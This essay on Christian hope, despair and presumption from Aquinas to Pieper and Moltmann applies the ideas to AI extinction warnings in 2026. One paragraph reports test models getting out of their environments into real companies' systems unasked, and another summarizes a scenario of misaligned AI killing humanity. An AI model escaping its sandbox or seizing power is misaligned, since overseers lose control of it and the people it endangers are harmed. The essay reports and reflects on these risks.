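# Christian hope and optimism in the face of AI extinction risk

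## Hope, optimism and the warnings about AI

In Christian theology, hope is the virtue of relying on God for a good that is hard to reach and not yet possessed. Optimism is the expectation that events will turn out well, whether it comes from evidence, temperament or belief in progress. Many theologians distinguish the two, though the words are near synonyms in everyday speech, and hold that a person can give up optimism and keep hope. This old distinction gained a new use in 2026, when researchers at leading AI companies said publicly that the technology they were building could kill everyone, and Christian writers had to work out what to tell readers who believed it.

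### A patient and her prognosis

Suppose a woman learns that about one in ten people with her cancer are alive after five years. That figure is a forecast, an estimate of how likely an outcome in this world is. If she expects to survive because she has always been lucky or has read about a new drug, she is an optimist. She hopes without being an optimist if she accepts the odds, wants to live, and goes in for treatment because a one-in-ten chance justifies a hard year.

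She could also despair, treating her recovery as already lost and no longer seeking it, perhaps by canceling the treatment, which would make the forecast worse. Or she could fall into presumption, treating her recovery as already secured and no longer seeking it rightly, skipping the treatment because she expects God or her strong constitution to heal her. She was complacent in the months before the diagnosis, when she felt the lump and did nothing because she assumed it would pass or did not matter. A complacent person has no use for hope, since she sees nothing hard standing between her and what she wants.

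If the woman is a Christian, she has two kinds of hope. Her hope of recovery is an everyday hope, one for a particular outcome such as health, peace or, at the largest scale, humanity's survival. Her ultimate hope is for final life with God, and dying of cancer does not defeat it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017) recounts nearly the same case from the French philosopher Gabriel Marcel, in which an invalid who hopes to be well by a certain date risks despair when the date passes. The invalid overcomes that risk by realizing that "everything is not necessarily lost if there is no cure."

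Human extinction is only partly comparable to a patient's death. When a patient dies, her children, town and church live on, and some of her everyday hopes can still be fulfilled. Extinction would end all of these at once, so a believer who faces it has only the ultimate hope left.

### What philosophers mean by hope

Most recent philosophers start from the standard account, on which to hope for an outcome is to want it and believe it possible. J. P. Day's 1969 version requires only that the hoper assign the outcome "some degree of probability, however small." R. S. Downie, writing in 1963, ruled out outcomes that are certain. A person can therefore hope for an outcome she wants whenever she gives it a probability above 0 and below 1. Optimism, on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's analysis, requires the same desire and a probability above one half, or at least one higher than the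 evidence leads other people to assign. So a woman given a one-in-ten chance of a cure can hope for one, but she cannot be optimistic unless she thinks her chances are better than that.

Philosophers disagree over whether it is reasonable to hope for something very unlikely. Darrel Moellendorf and Katie Stockdale hold that hope is rational only if the outcome has some minimum probability. Andy Mueller proposes a looser test, under which a person cannot rationally hope for something they know will not happen.

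Despair poses a different difficulty for the standard account of hope as desire plus belief. Two patients may have the same prognosis and an equally strong wish to live, yet one hopes while the other despairs. The standard account does not distinguish them, because their desires and beliefs are identical. Chignell (2022) reports that specialists nearly all agree that desire plus belief is not enough, but agree little on what to add. Andrew Chignell himself proposes that the difference lies in attention, with the hopeful patient dwelling on the cure as possible and the despairing one on the cure as improbable. Ariel Meirav instead proposes that it lies in how people view whatever the outcome depends on, such as nature, fate or God. Someone who regards that power as good will hope, and someone who does not will despair. This is close to what Christians say, but it does not easily explain why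 people hope to win a lottery, or hope for justice under a government they think is wicked.

Philip Pettit suggests that a person with substantial hope acts as if the prospect were good, whatever the odds. Adrienne Martin objects that hopeful people don't usually describe themselves that way. She thinks they accept the odds as they are and judge them good enough to try. The dispute matters to anyone facing a grave forecast, because hope involves some pretending about the odds on Pettit's view but not on Martin's.

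### What theologians add

Theological hope differs from the patient's hope of a cure in what the person hopes for and in the reason for expecting it. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian whose definition most later writers use, still defined hope as directed at a future good that is difficult but possible to attain. In *Hope*, an entry in the *St Andrews Encyclopaedia of Theology*, the theologian Olli-Pekka Vainio identifies the object of hope in the New Testament as Jesus Christ, the resurrection of the dead and the coming of God's kingdom. Earthly wellbeing does not appear to be among the main promises. Vainio finds the reason for this hope in Paul's remark that Abraham "hoped against hope", meaning that Abraham relied on God's promise when the natural course of events gave him no reason to expect anything. Augustine concluded in the fifth century that Christians should not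 count on things turning out well in this life, though their earthly hopes can point them to the final one.

Christian hope belongs to eschatology, the branch of theology concerned with the last things: death, judgment, resurrection and the final renewal of the world. If this hope is for resurrection and renewal, and rests on God's promises, then a survival curve or a probability of extinction does not bear on it directly, because neither is evidence about whether God keeps promises. A believer can therefore, in Vainio's terms, abandon optimism and still retain a more fundamental hope against the evidence.

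On the standard account, one cannot hope for an outcome one is certain of, but Aquinas and other Christian authors think one can be confident or even certain of what one hopes for, as long as this falls short of knowledge. Much of the later argument depends on this difference. The believer relies on God to bring about the end that God has promised, which is a far stronger attitude than that of the cancer patient, who believes only that a cure is possible.

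Vainio briefly raises human extinction, with a comet, a solar flare and a reversal of the Earth's magnetic field as the examples. The entry leaves open how far Christian hope concerns this world and how far the next. By late 2026 the extinction scenario that most people were arguing about was one caused by AI.

### How AI might cause extinction

The argument begins with AI systems that can do AI research. Such a system can help build a better one, which can then help build one better still. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. If the loop runs fast, it could produce superintelligence, which the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

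Such a system would be dangerous because nobody has solved alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue reliably what its makers intend. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at the AI company Anthropic that works on overseeing models, wrote in a personal capacity in September 2026 that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). A misaligned superintelligence would have aims that no one chose and would be better than people at hacking and gaining resources. It would not need to hate people to harm them, because they would be in its way. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed scenario of this kind with two endings, one of them more hopeful. In the other, AI kills all humans by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and datacentres,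 according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

People dispute each step. The loop may run slowly, and the companies hope that stronger models will work out how to make later models safe. But there is now some evidence on the middle step. During the summer of 2026, models under test at Anthropic and OpenAI got out of their test environments and into the systems of real companies, although no one had asked them to. Those incidents fall far short of showing a wish to kill anyone, but they do suggest that the makers have less control over what a model does than they would like.

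### The warnings as they stand in late 2026

Warnings that AI could cause human extinction predate 2026. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the group AI Impacts, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure was 10% when the question was about losing control of advanced systems. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. That month Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google to speak freely about the risk.

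Warnings about AI reached a much larger audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that both companies were racing toward self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives." According to Fortune (2026), Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, while Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days. *AISN #81*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), describes a surge of public attention, which the heads of AI companies increased by calling for a slowdown themselves. Coxon's charge was narrower than many retellings of it. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that Coxon considered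 the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure around it, but did not call it fake.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then publicly backed Coxon. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," Hubinger wrote, and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reports that Hubinger also said in the post that Anthropic is trying its best, but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one. According to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'*, Hubinger considers the risk from current models low but worries about what recursive self-improvement may produce.

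The 10% figure is one well-placed person's judgment and should carry about that much weight. The word "optimism" also fits the case poorly. If the true figure were close to 10%, humanity would have a nearly 90% chance of surviving the decade, and by the encyclopedia's definition anyone who wanted that outcome would count as an optimist. Yet hardly anyone read Hubinger's post as good news, because a forecast that favors survival can still be terrifying when everyone might die.

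Critics say that the companies talk up the danger to raise their own valuations and to invite regulation that would favor them as incumbents. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports this charge, but also describes months of conversations with dozens of insiders who sounded more and more frightened. The suspicion is reasonable, given that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. It is less convincing in Hubinger's case because, as Newton points out, Hubinger was issuing such warnings in 2022, before Anthropic's model Claude existed. That is a reason to think Hubinger is sincere, though it doesn't show that the estimate is right.

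Forecasts of when dangerous systems might arrive have also shortened, though not steadily. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, announced that its new model's date for the full automation of coding was about three to five years later than its old model's. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

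The largest shift came on November 10. The independent evaluator METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the speedup. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this meant AI had accelerated progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that much acceleration by November had been under 4% even in their most aggressive model. They all now think an AI able to replace a company's entire staff of human researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

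These dates are for capabilities. Predicting extinction also requires assuming that alignment fails. The group fears it will, since it thinks companies are not on track to align such a system, and it urges a pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collects other revisions from the same weeks, including a prediction by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz also notes that many people remain skeptical.

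Someone whose peace of mind followed the AI Futures Project's dates would have felt better in December 2025, worse in April and much worse in November. Theologians who separate hope from optimism offer a steadier footing than that. Whether they can deliver it depends on three questions:

- Is hope independent of forecasts about this world? Everyday hopes plainly are not, and Christians have those too. A parent who hopes that her children will grow old has reason to care whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 50%.
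- Does hope still contain a confident claim about the final outcome? A person who trusts that God will raise the dead and renew the world has a view about how things turn out. That could be optimism after all, with the date moved beyond the end of history.
- Does hope change what a person does? The patient who hopes turns up for treatment. Vainio records the secular complaint that hope fixed on another world encourages resignation in this one, and a believer whose deepest hope would survive human extinction might, on the face of it, have less reason to work at preventing it.

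## Hope as a virtue between despair and presumption, from Aquinas to Pieper

Most later theology of hope draws on two verses in Paul's letter to the Romans. In Romans 4:18, Abraham, hoping against hope, relies on God's promise. In Romans 8:24, Paul adds that nobody hopes for what they can already see. So a person who hopes relies on someone for something they do not yet have. Thomas Aquinas developed this idea into a precise account in the *Summa Theologiae*, a theology textbook written between about 1265 and 1273. Josef Pieper, a German Catholic philosopher, restated that account in the twentieth century, when it had become possible to imagine humanity destroying itself.

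### Hope as a feeling and hope as a virtue

Aquinas discusses hope first as a passion, meaning a movement of feeling, and later as a virtue. Vainio finds four conditions in Aquinas's definition of the passion: what a person hopes for must be good, in the future, difficult to get, and possible. Each condition distinguishes hope from another state, since people fear what is bad, enjoy what they already have, simply want what is easy to get, and despair of what seems impossible.

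*Aquinas on the Passion of Despair* explains that despair, as a passion, has the same object as hope, a good that is hard to obtain. Of two climbers who both want to reach the same summit, one may hope and start up while the other despairs and turns back.

As feelings, hope and despair are neither virtues nor vices, because almost anything that raises confidence can cause hope. The Catholic Treasury Network's summary of Aquinas lists youth, thoughtlessness and drink among the causes, and notes that experience can produce either hope or despair. This kind of hope makes people act with more energy, which is good or bad depending on what they are attempting. Much of what people now call optimism would be hope of this kind, a matter of temperament.

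In *Question 17. Hope, considered in itself*, from New Advent's online text of the *Summa*, Aquinas argues that hope is a virtue. He reasons that a thing can be possible for us either through our own power or through someone else's help. When a person hopes for something as possible through God's help, the hope rests on the right support. For Aquinas, that is enough to make it a virtue, a settled disposition that makes a person and the person's acts good.

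Aquinas argues that a believer should hope chiefly for eternal life, which is the enjoyment of God. An effect must be in proportion to its cause, he reasons, so the good to expect from God's infinite power is also infinite, and only eternal life is such a good. "We should hope from Him for nothing less than Himself," he writes. The believer therefore hopes to reach God and relies on God's help to do so.

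Theological hope depends on faith, not on the condition of the world. Aquinas holds that faith comes first, because a person must believe that eternal life is attainable and that God is ready to help before hoping for either. Someone without this belief cannot acquire theological hope by being cheerful or brave, and someone who loses the belief also loses the hope.

### The sense in which hope is certain

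In the article *Whether there is certainty in the hope of a wayfarer?*, Aquinas raises three objections to the idea that hope is certain. The first is that certainty belongs to the intellect, while hope belongs to the will. The second is that nobody in this life can know for certain that they are in a state of grace. The third is that many people who hope for eternal happiness never reach it.

Aquinas holds that the certainty of hope comes from faith. The believer is certain of God's power and mercy, and relies on those rather than on any grace already received. If someone who hopes is still lost, it is because that person chose to sin.

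Christian hope is certain of God's help but not of one's own salvation, much as a climber can be sure that her rope will hold and still know that she could untie it. Vainio uses the term "conjectural certainty" for the majority view in Western and Eastern Christianity, that one cannot be absolutely sure of one's salvation but can trust in God's goodness. The stronger claim, that a believer can be infallibly assured of salvation, is more typical of some Reformed Protestants.

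Hope, for Aquinas, is more than an attitude because it includes a confident claim about what God can and will do for those who seek God. If God does not exist, the claim is false. The claim does not cover events in history. Aquinas does not conclude from God's power and mercy that a war will end, that a patient will recover or that humanity will last another century.

### The two ways of losing hope

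A person can commit the sin of despair, which is more than a feeling of defeat, without losing faith. According to the Catholic Treasury Network's summary, they may believe that God can pardon every sin but, through a corrupted judgment of their own case, abandon all hope of being pardoned. Aquinas considers unbelief and hatred of God worse in themselves, but he thinks despair is more dangerous to the person because someone who has given up on the good has no reason left to resist other sins. Despair arises especially from sloth, a spiritual laziness that keeps the soul from struggling with difficulties.

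Aquinas distinguishes two forms of presumption in a passage available from the Christian Classics Ethereal Library. In the first, people rely on their own power to do something beyond it. Aquinas traces this to a desire for glory and says that such people are drawn especially to novelties. In the second, people rely on God wrongly, expecting pardon without repentance or glory without merit, as if God would never punish anyone as important as they are.

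This second form is easy to confuse with hope because both trust in God. In another translation from CCEL, Aquinas writes that "hope trusts ordinately, and presumption inordinately." The presumptuous person errs by expecting God to deliver the end without the means God has attached to it, not by overestimating God's power.

Aquinas argues that nobody can trust God's help too much, so hope in God is not a midpoint between despair and presumption in the way that courage is a midpoint between cowardice and rashness. A presumptuous person therefore needs to repent rather than hope less. Hope for lesser goods does lie between two extremes, which matters a great deal when the hope is for human survival.

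### Pieper and the traveler who has not arrived

Pieper had expected to make a career in the social sciences, but according to Wald's *Viatorische Existenz* (2020), the Nazi seizure of power closed off that path, and he turned to writing short books on the virtues. *On Hope* (1935) starts from a medieval term, *status viatoris*, the condition of someone on the way. Its counterpart, *status comprehensoris*, is the condition of someone who has arrived and possesses the happiness the traveler was seeking. Every human being is on the way until death, and hope is the virtue that suits that condition.

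The book was partly a reply to Martin Heidegger, whose *Being and Time* (1927) had described human existence as being toward death. Pieper agreed that Heidegger was right to oppose philosophers who made death seem harmless, and that creatures do live close to nothingness. But he argued that every living thing strives toward its own fulfillment, just as a traveler looks forward to arriving and not merely to finishing the walk. Pieper wrote that death is the end of the way but not its meaning.

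Pieper used this idea to describe the two vices in a new way. In a passage that Wald quotes, he writes that they falsely turn the "not yet" of fulfillment into either a "not" or an "already". Despair assumes that fulfillment will not come, and presumption assumes that it has already come. For Aquinas, the despairing sinner misjudged the mercy available to him. Pieper adds that the sinner is also wrong about time, because he claims to know an ending that nobody has reached. Jürgen Moltmann adopted this description in *Theology of Hope* (1964).

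Pieper's version is easy to apply to grave forecasts but also easy to misapply. In his sense, people anticipate the outcome when they live as though it were settled, whether they put the chance of extinction at 10% or even 90%. A scientist who gives humanity a 10% chance of dying out within a decade has not done this, because a probability leaves the outcome open.

Pieper also thought that optimism could disguise despair. His 1955 essay *The Obscurity of Hope and Despair*, which the Eighth Day Institute republished in 2021, returns to sloth in its older sense of refusing to become what God calls a person to be, rather than avoiding work. Slothful people cannot bear their own company, so they escape into work for its own sake or an endless search for things to look at, and surround both with forced cheer and loud talk of progress. This describes some people well, but as a diagnosis of a whole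 society it is nearly impossible to check, because Pieper can count both cheerfulness and gloom as signs of despair.

### The hope that appears when other hopes fail

Pieper's *Hope and History* (1967) asks what becomes of hope if humanity might destroy itself. Pieper begins with Immanuel Kant, who asked in the 1790s whether the human race was constantly improving. Kant considered decline but dismissed it at once, because a race that kept getting worse would eventually wipe itself out. Public Discourse (2021), an American online journal, summarizes Pieper's reply in one word, "Hiroshima." Pieper wrote, "Anyone investigating the historical future of man cannot exclude the possibility of total catastrophe."

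Pieper examines how people ordinarily use the word "hope" before asking whether hope survives that possibility. His most vivid examples come from a recorded English lecture on the same theme, Engage Wisdom's *Hope Beyond History's Horizon*. Nobody hopes for nightfall, which will come anyway, or for a glass of wine that is already on the table. If a carpenter, after a long talk about the design, says he hopes he will manage to build the desk, the customer should find another carpenter. We hope only for what is not wholly within our control. If the classless society were coming by a law of nature, as some Marxists believed, nobody could hope for it.

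People can lose a thousand everyday hopes without becoming hopeless, so Pieper asks which hope a person would have to lose to have none left. French uses *espoir*, which has a plural, for everyday hopes and *espérance* for the ultimate hope that remains when they are lost. Pieper turned to a physician for evidence that this distinction exists outside theology.

Herbert Plügge, who worked at the university hospital in Heidelberg, studied patients who had just learned that they were incurably ill and people who had tried to kill themselves. Their ordinary hopes were for things that might come to them from the outside world, such as success or bodily health. When those hopes collapsed, Plügge, apparently to his own surprise, saw a different one appear. It had no identifiable object, and he described it as a hope for wholeness as a person, concerned with what someone is rather than what someone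 has. Certainty that they would not recover could even free patients from a kind of captivity to their illness.

Plügge called the first sort common or everyday hopes, a label Pieper found too dismissive. Pieper's own examples include good weather, a friend's recovery and avoiding a third world war.

The observations are suggestive, but they are not enough to support Pieper's argument. Pieper does not say in his lecture how many of the patients found this deeper hope, and those who did were not necessarily hoping for God. Plügge describes the hope as one for wholeness as a person, and Pieper adds the step from there to salvation. But Pieper does not claim that disappointment leads to this hope automatically. It offers what he calls an invitation, which a person is free to decline.

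Many people seem to decline it or never receive it. Randall B. Smith, in an essay also called *Hope and History*, retells two stories from Viktor Frankl, a psychiatrist who survived the Nazi concentration camps. A fellow prisoner dreamed that liberation would come on March 30, 1945. As the date approached and the war news stayed bad, he fell ill, and he died on March 31. The camp's chief doctor also told Frankl that deaths rose sharply between Christmas 1944 and New Year, which he believed was because prisoners had counted on being home for Christmas. In both stories, people died after their everyday hopes failed. The evidence consists of a survivor's anecdotes and a doctor's guess about causes, but it is at least as good as Plügge's.

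Smith concludes that only hope founded on faith can endure. Frankl encouraged prisoners to think of someone who was waiting for them, but Smith points out that many of those people were already dead. Together, the two sets of observations suggest that losing an everyday hope can uncover a deeper one but does not create it. That is a reason to be cautious about telling frightened people that despair about the world will bring them closer to God.

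Pieper also claims that the deeper hope cannot be disappointed. We wait for its fulfillment until we die, so we can never find in our lifetime that it has failed. People can abandon it, but abandoning it is despair. This reasoning establishes only that nobody will live to see the hope refuted, which is equally true of many false beliefs about what follows death. Pieper accepts the consequence that the hope is absurd unless it is fulfilled after death.

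### Whether history can end badly

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit scientist who believed that evolution was carrying humanity toward Christ, heard Pieper lecture on the hope of martyrs in Paris in 1951 and thought the whole approach defeatist. Teilhard stressed that humanity was a young species, full of possibilities. Pieper answered that humanity's evolutionary youth doesn't settle whether it will kill itself, because that is a question about history and depends on what free people decide.

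Pieper illustrated the difference with traffic deaths. A statistician could have predicted, some years ahead, roughly how many people would die on the roads of Danzig in April 1945. But by then, Pieper says, the city no longer existed and had no traffic. The example is a good reason not to trust any trend too far, and it applies equally to confident predictions of doom and of survival. It does not show that estimates are worthless, because a forecaster who puts the risk of extinction at 10% has already admitted that human choices could turn out either way.

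Pieper's next step is more doubtful. He argues that no future state of humanity can be a real object of hope if it leaves out death, because those now hoping for it will not live to see it and those already dead have missed it. Yet parents hope that their grandchildren will live in peace, and would not call this hope empty just because they expect to be dead by then. Aquinas leaves more room for such hope. He says that hope aims first at one's own good, but love makes another person's good count as one's own, so we can hope for others with the same virtue.

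In *Prophecy, Apocalyptics, and the End of History*, an excerpt from the last chapter of his book that the Eighth Day Institute republished in 2021, Pieper rejects every attempt to date the end of history, citing Aquinas against the date-setters of the thirteenth century. He reads the Book of Revelation as teaching that history, seen from within, will end in something hard to distinguish from catastrophe, a worldwide tyranny of evil, but that the final outcome will be resurrection and a new heaven and earth. Readiness for a catastrophic end therefore cannot cripple Christian hope, whether that end is death, martyrdom, the defeat of the good or world domination by evil.

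Pieper's reasoning about a world tyranny should also cover human extinction, though it is a different catastrophe, since he expects fulfillment to come from beyond death and not from survivors. He also denies that this makes the present world unimportant. In his view, God will bring this same created world to fulfillment, and nothing good, just or beautiful in its history will be lost.

Pieper's practical advice is modest. In the passage that Public Discourse quotes, a person with true hope puts less energy into militant plans for the future and more into "doing daily whatever is prudent, good, and just at the time." Pieper says in the lecture that he does not mean to discourage great political decisions, which may be exactly what is now good and just. But his advice gives little guidance on how much effort preventing a catastrophe deserves compared with other good work.

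### When the good at stake is humanity's survival

Human survival meets Aquinas's four conditions for an object of hope, because it is good, future, difficult and still possible. But Pieper says it is not the object of theological hope. In *The Obscurity of Hope and Despair*, he lists the hope that humanity "may be saved from destroying itself" with hopes for a happy old age and for peace on earth. He does not object to these hopes, but they are natural ones. Having them does not make a person good, since a tyrant may also sincerely want humanity to survive.

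A believer who thinks extinction likely, or even nearly certain, has therefore not committed the sin of despair. She may have misread the evidence, but that is a different kind of mistake. She would despair in Aquinas's sense if she decided that God's help was no longer available to her, or that seeking God was pointless because the world was ending.

A person who hopes in God can still despair of particular things. In Question 17, Aquinas says that hope for such things has a mean, which people miss when they presume beyond their capability or despair of what they are capable of. An engineer who could make a dangerous technology safer, but stops because she thinks everyone is doomed, has despaired of something within her power. She has not despaired if she moves to another project because good evidence shows that the first cannot work. What lies within a person's power is a question of fact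 that forecasts help to answer, so the right attitude to survival depends on the odds, although hope in God does not.

Presumption about survival can also take either form. A company that builds a machine it does not know how to control, trusting that it will manage, fits quite closely with Aquinas's account of relying on one's own power, including the attraction to novelties. Aquinas does not treat ambition alone as the fault. In *Of Presumption*, a separate question on the moral vice, he says that a person may attempt a good deed that needs God's help if they are confident in that help.

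The other form of presumption would be a believer who takes no precautions because God would never let humanity die out. Aquinas's own examples concern pardon and glory, so this extends his idea, but she too expects the end without the means. Whether she is also wrong to be confident depends on what God has promised. Some Christians believe that people will be alive on earth until Christ returns, which would rule out extinction before then. Even they would have no excuse for idleness, just as a sinner who is sure of God's mercy must still repent.

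Aquinas allows Christians to hope for survival as a lesser good. In Question 17, he considers the objection that Christians pray for the goods of this life and for deliverance from present evils, and replies that hope concerns eternal happiness chiefly, and other things "secondarily and as referred to eternal happiness." Love is one way to connect survival to eternal happiness, since a person who hopes for eternal life for others has reason to want them to live long enough to seek it. Christians may also hope in other people as secondary causes, so they may count on scientists and governments to help, as long as they do not treat them as the ultimate source of rescue. Grasso, a philosopher at Saint Louis University, accepts that hope for one's own eternal flourishing can look solitary and otherworldly, but argues that it is social from the start because it relies on another. Stefan Riedener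 has since applied Thomist ideas directly to existential risk.

Aquinas says that we should not ask God for any other good except with reference to eternal happiness, but most parents who pray that their children will grow old are not thinking of anything further. He could reply that loving a child means wanting the child's greatest good, which a long life can serve. But this reply makes it harder to explain how great a loss extinction would be if everyone who died in it went on to eternal happiness.

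Pieper does not resolve this, but he describes three attitudes that a believer would have to combine. The martyr, his model of hope, longs for eternal life, actively affirms the created world, and accepts that history may end in catastrophe. He admits that this combination is hard to endure and that Christians are always tempted to simplify it. Some keep only the longing for heaven and lose interest in history. Others devote themselves to changing the world and forget that they hope for anything else. Still others accept the catastrophe so completely that they turn against creation.

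## Moltmann's Theology of Hope, 1964

Jürgen Moltmann, a German Protestant theologian, thought the churches still longed for heaven but had lost interest in history. He published *Theology of Hope* in 1964 to correct this. Critics soon accused him of the opposite mistake, of caring so much about changing the world that he forgot what else Christians hope for. In *Not optimistic*, the theologian Miroslav Volf (2004) credits the book with showing that hope, unlike optimism, does not depend on people's circumstances.

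### A firestorm and a prison camp

Moltmann grew up in a Hamburg family that had almost no contact with the church, and he wanted to study mathematics and physics. The German military drafted his school class to man anti-aircraft guns, and in July 1943 a week of air raids started a firestorm in the city. A bomb tore apart the friend standing next to him but left Moltmann unhurt. According to Lösel (2025), in *Jürgen Moltmann*, he cried out to God that night for the first time in his life. He asked where God was, rather than why God allowed such things. He also asked why he was alive when his friend was dead, a question he was still trying to answer more than sixty years later.

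British soldiers captured Moltmann in the Netherlands in February 1945. In *Stubborn Hope*, a Christianity Today interview, he recalls losing all hope in a prison camp in Belgium, where his captors showed the prisoners large photographs of Auschwitz and Bergen-Belsen. Many of his comrades gave up and died, and at the time he would have been happier to join them. Then an American chaplain handed out New Testaments with the Psalms. Moltmann recognized his own situation in Psalm 39, and when he read Jesus' cry on the cross that God had forsaken him, he felt that Jesus would understand him.

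Pieper thought that losing everyday hopes could uncover a deeper one. Moltmann's experience supports this better than that of the Heidelberg patients, because the hope he found was plainly in God. But other men in his situation found no such hope. Ordinary kindness also helped him. *El futuro de la esperanza* (Rojas Contreras, 2025) describes how Scottish workers and their families welcomed the German prisoners without reproach, which Moltmann said had made them human again. He remained a prisoner until 1947 and then studied theology at Göttingen.

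### What Moltmann took from Bloch

In 1960 Moltmann read *The Principle of Hope*, a three-volume work by the German Jewish Marxist philosopher Ernst Bloch, whom he met the following year. Christianity Today's *Jürgen Moltmann Apostle of Christian Hope* (1974) quotes a summary of Bloch's main ideas: the universe, history and human nature are all unfinished, so something truly new can appear, and utopia is therefore possible.

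Bloch was an atheist who drew much of this from the Bible. In Exodus, God tells Moses "I will be what I will be". Sea of Faith Network's *Ernst Bloch* explains that Bloch took this name to mean the future possibility of a liberated people. An encyclopedia entry also titled *Theology of Hope* reports that he thanked Jesus for emptying heaven of God and putting a human messiah in God's place. Bloch liked to say that only an atheist can be a good Christian. According to the Bucerius Institute's *Hope, Messianism, and Atheism in Ernst Bloch and Jürgen Moltmann*, he added that only a Christian can be a good atheist, and Moltmann later claimed that Bloch had borrowed this line from him.

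Moltmann accepted that the future is open and that hope can change the present, and he borrowed Bloch's description of God as having "future as his essential nature." He rejected Bloch's atheism, but his main objection was that Bloch's social hopes left out the dead. A just society, if it ever comes, will come too late for everyone who died before it, so Moltmann wanted to add the hope of resurrection. Pieper also objected to hopes that leave out death, but he concluded that they were not real hopes. Moltmann thought only that they were incomplete, which is easier to accept.

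Karl Barth, the leading Protestant theologian of the older generation, read the book in a Basel hospital in November 1964. In a letter reproduced in Goroncy's *Karl Barth on Jürgen Moltmann’s Theology of Hope* (2008), he told Moltmann that he had been looking for decades for "the child of peace and promise", someone younger who would go beyond his own work. He did not think Moltmann was that person. According to a summary of the letter in *Moltmann, Barth, Bloch, and Blumhardt (any 'B's missing?)* (2017), Barth wondered whether Moltmann had absorbed all of theology into eschatology and simply baptized Bloch's principle.

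Moltmann denied it, saying he had wanted to do something parallel to Bloch, based on God's promises to Israel and the resurrection of Jesus. Rojas Contreras accepts the denial but concedes that Bloch's concepts, including his idea of a reality that is "not yet", clearly influenced the book.

### Hope that starts from a promise

Moltmann opens *Theology of Hope* by complaining that Christians had turned eschatology into an appendix. They had assigned resurrection and judgment to the last day, with no bearing on the days before it. People who wanted the world to change then took their hopes elsewhere, often to movements hostile to the church. For Moltmann, the whole of Christianity is "hope, forward looking and forward moving."

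Moltmann acknowledges that nobody has experienced the future and that general truths come from things that keep happening. Experience can therefore describe the future only as far as the future repeats the present. If something entirely new is coming, experience cannot reveal it, so Moltmann concludes that hope must come from a promise.

Moltmann defines a promise as the announcement of a reality that does not yet exist. When God makes the promise, its fulfillment need not grow out of anything already present, and it may look impossible by present standards. Moltmann thinks that people come to know God by recalling what God promised Israel and then did, whereas Greek philosophers reasoned their way to an eternal and unchanging being. His main example is the Israelites' arrival in Canaan. Once they had the promised land, they kept worshipping the God who had led them there, rather than treating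 the promise as finished and turning to the local gods of farming, because each fulfillment led them to expect more.

An ordinary statement is true when it agrees with the facts, but God's promise of life to dying people contradicts the facts they can see until he keeps it. Wishful thinking also contradicts the facts, so Moltmann needs a way to tell the two apart.

Moltmann bases Christian hope on the resurrection. Jesus died forsaken by God, and God raised him. Moltmann takes this as the beginning of a future in which God overcomes death for humanity and the earth. He judges Christian claims about the future by whether they rest on the person and history of Jesus, and he calls those that do not utopian.

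Moltmann's argument depends on the belief that the resurrection happened. In a passage that Christianity Today quoted in 1974, he wrote that the resurrection "escapes historical verification, since there are no historical analogies." Historians can establish who was involved but not the event itself. His evangelical critic thought this conceded too much. Like Aquinas, Moltmann puts faith before hope, and his argument gives readers who do not already believe in the resurrection little reason to do so.

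Moltmann writes that such a hope "causes not rest but unrest, not patience but impatience." People who trust that God opposes death cannot accept death, or a world that tolerates it. They therefore begin to suffer from things that others, who expect nothing beyond what they see, eventually adjust to, gladly or not.

This is Moltmann's reply to the charge that hope for another world breeds resignation in this one. It works better as an account of what this hope ought to do than as a description of believers. Many have taken the resurrection as a reason to endure injustice quietly, and Moltmann's book begins by criticizing them.

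Moltmann also connects ultimate hope to everyday hopes more closely than Pieper did. He calls hopes for attainable goals and visible changes "minor hopes", and argues that Christians should not assign them to a separate sphere while keeping a purely spiritual hope for themselves. In his view, Christians should take up the hope for peace, for example, and encourage and direct it, while denying that peace would be salvation.

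Moltmann thinks the most serious objection to hope is that it cheats people of the present. He quotes the seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal, who observed that people who are always preparing to be happy never are. Moltmann replies that expectation lets a person accept the whole of the present, including its grief, because God's promises give a future even to the dying and the dead. That may well describe how hope feels to someone who has it, but it does not rule out that some people have wasted their lives waiting.

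### Despair, presumption and the status quo

Moltmann takes his account of presumption and despair from Pieper, but he gives despair a larger place. While Christians usually say that sin began with the wish to be like God, Moltmann thinks people are at least as likely to sin through weariness and timidity, by not wanting to be what God asks of them. He thinks believers are guilty mainly because of the good they have left undone.

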